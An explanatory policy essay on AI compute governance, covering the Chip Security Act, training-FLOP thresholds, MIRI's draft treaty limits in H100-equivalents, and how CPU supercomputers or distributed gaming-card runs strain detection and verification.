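Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that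 representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible for the company. Nvidia did not confirm this.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that would also make chip manufacturers report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence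 software, which can track the location of its processors.

The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which then still needed a House vote. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that people whose information leads to successful enforcement could receive 10–30% of the fines collected.

These bills could make smuggling harder whether or not accelerators are strictly necessary, because buyers want them enough for smugglers to deal in them. But a tracking rule for American exports would not put a location check in an LX2 or a Huawei Ascend, or reveal how a lawful owner uses a chip. If the Commerce Department used the export thresholds to define an advanced AI chip, the rule could also cover the RTX 5090 and some server CPUs.

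### Duties triggered by training FLOP

Some laws set thresholds for the training run instead of the chip, so the same threshold applies whether the run uses CPUs or H100s. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

Enforcing such duties still requires someone to know about the run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check for this notification before giving them access. The board compares this to banks checking customers' identities to prevent money laundering. At first the system would apply only to large runs.

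This assumes that the developer and the supplier are separate. Cloud companies usually know how many chip-hours a customer has used, because they charge for them. But a national laboratory that trains a model on its own supercomputer is its own supplier, and a group of volunteers with gaming cards may have none. So although the legal duty is the same whatever chip is used, the means of detecting a breach often depend on who owns the chip. The board also notes that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks tied to location.

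The same FLOP count can also produce models of different capability on different hardware. A method like SLIDE skips most of the arithmetic, so if it worked on language models, a developer could train a capable one and stay below the threshold. Training over slow links takes more arithmetic to reach the same quality, so a developer could reach the threshold with a less capable model.

Some of the checks the board describes could work with any chip. Inspectors could fit tamper-detecting power meters to record energy use, and monitors on the links between processors to record patterns of communication. These records might show that a machine was doing something unexpected, but they couldn't prove what it was computing.

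### Limits counted in H100-equivalents

The most restrictive of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI much smarter than people. It limits both training runs and the hardware that anyone may keep without monitoring:

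| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore do small training runs, but a run large enough to be banned would take impractically long.

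They write that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips, so they rely on total capacity. Their measure adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips in a cluster, and a separate limit applies to memory. They list "every supercomputer" as an example of what the draft covers, which would include LineShine. But the same approach also covers much more ordinary hardware:

| Chip | Approximate number that reaches the TPP limit |
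|---|---|
| H100 | 16 |
| LX2 | 33 |
| RTX 5090 | 38 |
| 128-core CPU with matrix units | 60 |
| Same CPU with its matrix units switched off | 480 |

If CPUs count, a business with about thirty of the latest two-processor servers could exceed the limit, and international monitoring would extend to the server rooms of many hospitals, universities and companies that have never trained a large model. Under the draft, countries should also avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computer hardware, which would be hard to do if ordinary server processors counted as AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that the definition of an AI chip needs to be more precise and that their numbers are guesses.

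Even the $6,900 Puro-2B project would have needed permission, because its 96 RTX 5090s exceeded the hardware limit and its training run exceeded 10²² FLOP.

Counting operations per second also exaggerates what CPUs can do in training. By TPP, LineShine is equivalent to about 22,000 H100s. At its fastest reported training speed, it does the work of about 3,900 H100s running at 40% utilisation. A regulator worried about hidden capacity might accept that exaggeration, but it would burden the owner of a scientific machine.

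The draft also assumes that inspectors can find the clusters it covers. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find.

### A state with a CPU supercomputer

Suppose a state has a machine like LineShine, which draws 42 megawatts, and owns no accelerators. A register of accelerators would show no capacity for large training runs in that state. The machine's processors would have no digital licences or location checks. A reporting duty based on FLOP would apply, but the state would be reporting on itself.

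However, the building would be hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 15 megawatts, so the machine uses almost three times the power of a site that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find. People learned of China's new Sunway machine even though China had not announced it.

Sastry and colleagues point out that most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware, so satellite images may not show whether a site does AI work. Even an inspector who knew what hardware was inside would have trouble telling what it was used for. LineShine, for example, trains interatomic potentials for chemists, which uses much of the same arithmetic as training a language model. Inspectors might need access to the programs, the saved models or the data to tell the two apart.

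How closely inspectors would have to watch depends on the rule. At its reported speed, LineShine would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, so an annual visit could easily miss a violation. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need dozens of such machines to finish within a few months, and a state could not easily hide that many.

### A scattered group with gaming cards

By contrast, a training run on volunteers' computers would be hard for satellites or power companies to detect. Pluralis' Node0-7.5B run used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world. If they had all been RTX 4090s, they would have drawn about 0.8 megawatts in total, spread over many homes and offices.

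The table shows how long different hardware would take to reach several amounts of compute. The RTX 4090 figures assume that each card achieves 18% of its peak 16-bit speed, as in the earlier example of a frontier run on gaming cards. The LineShine figures assume that it sustains its fastest reported speed. The H100 figures use Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

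| Training FLOP | 16 H100s | 1,700 RTX 4090s | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (MIRI's threshold for approval) | 7 days | 2 days | 2 hours |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's ban) | 2 years | 7 months | 8 days |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 20 years | 6 years | 75 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 1,000 years | 310 years | 10 years |

Gaming cards therefore leave only a small gap in a system designed to detect frontier runs, because the nearly two million cards needed for a run like Grok 4's would show up in sales figures. The gap is more serious for MIRI's much lower limit, which 1,700 cards could exceed in less than a year if they sustained the assumed speed. Node0 used only 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a sixth of the amount that would require approval.

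The MIRI draft covers chips that work together over a network, even in different places, so a group that pooled chips this way would be breaking the rules. Enforcing them would be difficult unless the group recruited openly, as Pluralis did. A group that had to stay secret would find it harder to attract thousands of strangers, though a company or state with its own cards would not need them.

Some useful work is too small for any of these tools to catch. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/500 of MIRI's lowest threshold. Shavit accepts that people can also secretly copy a finished model and run it on consumer hardware. He argues that preventing this through hardware would mean policing personal computers, which he considers ethically unacceptable.

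### What it would cost to close the gaps

Regulators could define coverage by what hardware can do instead of what its maker calls it, so that a register would include the LX2. It would be hard to set a threshold low enough to cover useful clusters without also covering thousands of ordinary server rooms. Adding a memory-bandwidth test, as export rules could, would exclude most of today's CPUs, but it would also miss gaming cards. A definition based on clusters is better than one based on single chips, since one RTX 5090 in a home matters much less than a thousand in a warehouse.

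A wider definition would also expose more people's work to inspection. Data centres hold medical records, bank transactions and private messages. This risk and the possible economic harm are two reasons why Sastry and colleagues would leave ordinary computing alone. Registering a CPU cluster's owner would do limited harm to privacy, but recording what its processors run would do much more.

Counting every large data centre, whatever chips it contains, would be a more limited way to cover CPU supercomputers. Owners would declare each site's location, power supply and main hardware, and inspectors would look more closely only where the hardware and network could support a large run.

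A power threshold low enough to catch dangerous accelerator clusters would also catch CPU clusters well before they could do the same work, because CPUs are less energy-efficient. A 10-megawatt site filled with H100s could train GPT-4 in about three months, while a site with the same power and LineShine's CPUs would need about 21 months. The threshold would not catch gaming cards spread across many sites.

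Declaring sites would have little effect on ordinary users' privacy, because it would not require information about their files or programs. Companies and armed forces would face greater risks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about location and computing capacity could reveal strategic secrets. Cloud companies would have to file reports on many buildings that do no AI training, and a central list of sites would be an attractive target for spies.

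Better algorithms create a different problem, because they let developers train more capable models each year under a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 0.2 after four years to keep capability at the same level, which is less than one RTX 5090. If it fell tenfold a year, the limit would have to drop to a single card in under two years. Enforcing that limit would mean registering home computers. Lowering a FLOP threshold at the same rate would put small companies and university laboratories under rules written for frontier developers.

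Scher and colleagues would slow this process by restricting research on better AI algorithms. That would protect the hardware limits but replace some surveillance of computers with surveillance of researchers. Under their draft, they would verify compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. They warn that enforcement could become much harder if researchers found a new approach to AI that needed fewer AI chips.

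Sastry and colleagues accept that some computing will remain ungovernable because controls on it would fail or do too much harm. They expect people with ordinary hardware to gain more dangerous capabilities over time, although the most capable models would still need large clusters as long as larger training runs kept producing better results. Governments could use those clusters to develop defences, such as tools for finding software flaws or detecting biological threats, before similar capabilities reached unmonitored computers.
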